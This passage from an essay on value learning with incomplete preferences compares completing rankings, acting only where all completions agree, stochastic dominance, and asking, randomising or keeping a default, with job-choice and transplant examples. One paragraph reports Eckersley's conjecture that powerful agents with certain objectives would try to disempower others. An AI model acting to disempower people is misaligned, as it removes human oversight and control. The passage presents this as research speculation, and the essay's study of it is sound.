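The designer could instead assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking each one must add up to at least 1, and one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of n principles, Eckersley's bound is 1/n. The system then has more to act on than it would with a partial order, because it can choose the option most likely to be best. But this approach treats the conflict as uncertainty about which ranking is correct, and there may be no correct ranking.

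Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with open-ended objectives and no uncertainty about them will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will do so only in response to a broad threat. He offers no proof. The signalling-game results of Benavoli and colleagues provide limited support, since an AI that is uncertain about a person's utility sometimes does better by deferring to that person.

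### Acting only where all completions agree

A learner could act only on the comparisons that hold in every completion, without choosing one. These are exactly the comparisons the person made and those that follow from them, so the learner never adds a preference.

The rule works well for eliminating options. If all seven teaching and research posts are available, it eliminates all but t₄ and r₃. But it doesn't decide between those two, so a learner that has to submit one application today can't use it to pick one. The learner can't use the rule to decide to submit no application either, because the person may also be unable to rank that option.

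Agreement becomes rarer as the number of criteria grows. Suppose each option's score on each criterion is random and independent, without ties. The probability that one of two options scores higher on every criterion is 50% with two criteria, 12.5% with four and about 0.2% with ten. With ten options and three criteria, the probability that one option is best on all three is 1%. Real criteria are often correlated, which makes agreement more common, as does a narrow range of acceptable trade-offs. But if a learner serves many people with different values, they will probably agree unanimously on few comparisons.

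When outcomes are uncertain, the designer also has to decide what the completions should agree about. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two sealed envelopes contains a teaching offer and which contains a research offer. Someone then adds €100 to the left envelope, too little to settle the person's choice between the jobs. The person has no preference between the envelopes' contents, whichever way the coin landed. But both envelopes offer an even chance of each job, and the left one also contains €100, so every expected utility function that values money ranks the left envelope higher.

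A learner that looked for agreement about the final outcomes would have no reason to take the left envelope. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) argues that rationality requires preferring the left one, because it gives the same chances of better outcomes. This seems right for a value learner, since the person gives up nothing by taking the extra money.

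A more troubling result is that all of a person's utility functions can also favour a gamble when the person prefers none of its possible outcomes to the alternative. Suppose a person has two utility functions, and a compromise job scores 4 on both. One specialist job scores 10 on the first function and 0 on the second, and another scores 0 on the first and 10 on the second. An even chance of either specialist job has an expected score of 5 on both functions, so both favour the gamble over the compromise. Yet whichever specialist job the person gets, they will not prefer it to the compromise they gave up, because it scores lower on one of the functions.

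This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that a person should prefer one lottery to another only if they prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options cannot satisfy both this principle and independence. Complete preferences with an expected utility function satisfy both, because a lottery with a higher expected utility must have some outcome with a higher utility. This is an advantage of completing preferences, and unlike the money pump argument, it does not depend on the agent being short-sighted.

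### Asking, randomising or keeping a default

Eckersley suggests that if the completions disagree, a system might do nothing, ask for help, choose at random or search harder for a clearly better option. Searching is a good first step. If the learner finds a research post that also involves teaching and pays more than b, the person may prefer it to both b and c. If no such option exists, the learner needs another way to proceed.

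Keeping a default means changing the current situation only if every completion ranks the change as better. This protects the person from changes they never asked for, but it makes the result depend on where they started. If completions rank b and c differently, someone who has either one keeps it. The rule also suits some situations badly. For example, a patient who cannot choose between two treatments should not go without treatment just because completions rank the treatments differently.

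Randomising is quick and favours neither option. Wang considers it appropriate for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for a choice like the one Jean-Paul Sartre's student faced, between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother. Wang adds that a random choice breaks the link between an agent's reasons and its action, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

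Randomising at every step can also bring back the money pump. The table compares several rules in two situations. In the first, the agent starts with b and can swap it for c, then c for a. In the second, it starts with a and can swap it for c, then c for b. In both, the second swap is available only if the agent accepts the first.

| Rule | Starts with b | Starts with a |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the default at each step | b | a |
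| Toss a coin for each unranked swap | b 50%, c 25%, a 25% | a 50%, c 25%, b 25% |
| Use the ranking b, a, c, one step at a time | b | a |
| Plan ahead and exclude inferior results | b or c | b or c |

The third row shows that an agent with a complete ranking can still be short-sighted. An agent that ranks b above a and a above c refuses to swap a for c, so it can never swap c for b. Planning ahead avoids the inferior result in both situations, with or without complete preferences. A learner that randomises should therefore do so only once, to pick among the acceptable plans, and then follow the plan it picked.

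Asking the person is the best response when the choice matters to them and there is time. They may be the only one who can settle it, and asking lets them change their mind or suggest another option. But a self-driving car cannot ask about every trade-off between comfort and speed, and a trading system has even less time. Frequent questions may also lead people to answer carelessly.

A learner can avoid some of these problems by asking about rules in advance. Wang describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating livers for transplant. Some rules gave the sickest patients access to livers from farther away, which took longer to transport. The researchers discarded any rule that was worse than another on at least one measure and better on none, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once policymakers choose a rule, software can rank the patients for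 each liver without asking them again.

This is still a completion, but the people responsible for the trade-off choose it and can revise it later. The approach works less well for an individual whose priorities change with the situation. A person who agrees to put salary first when comparing similar jobs may not want the same rule to decide whether they should leave teaching.
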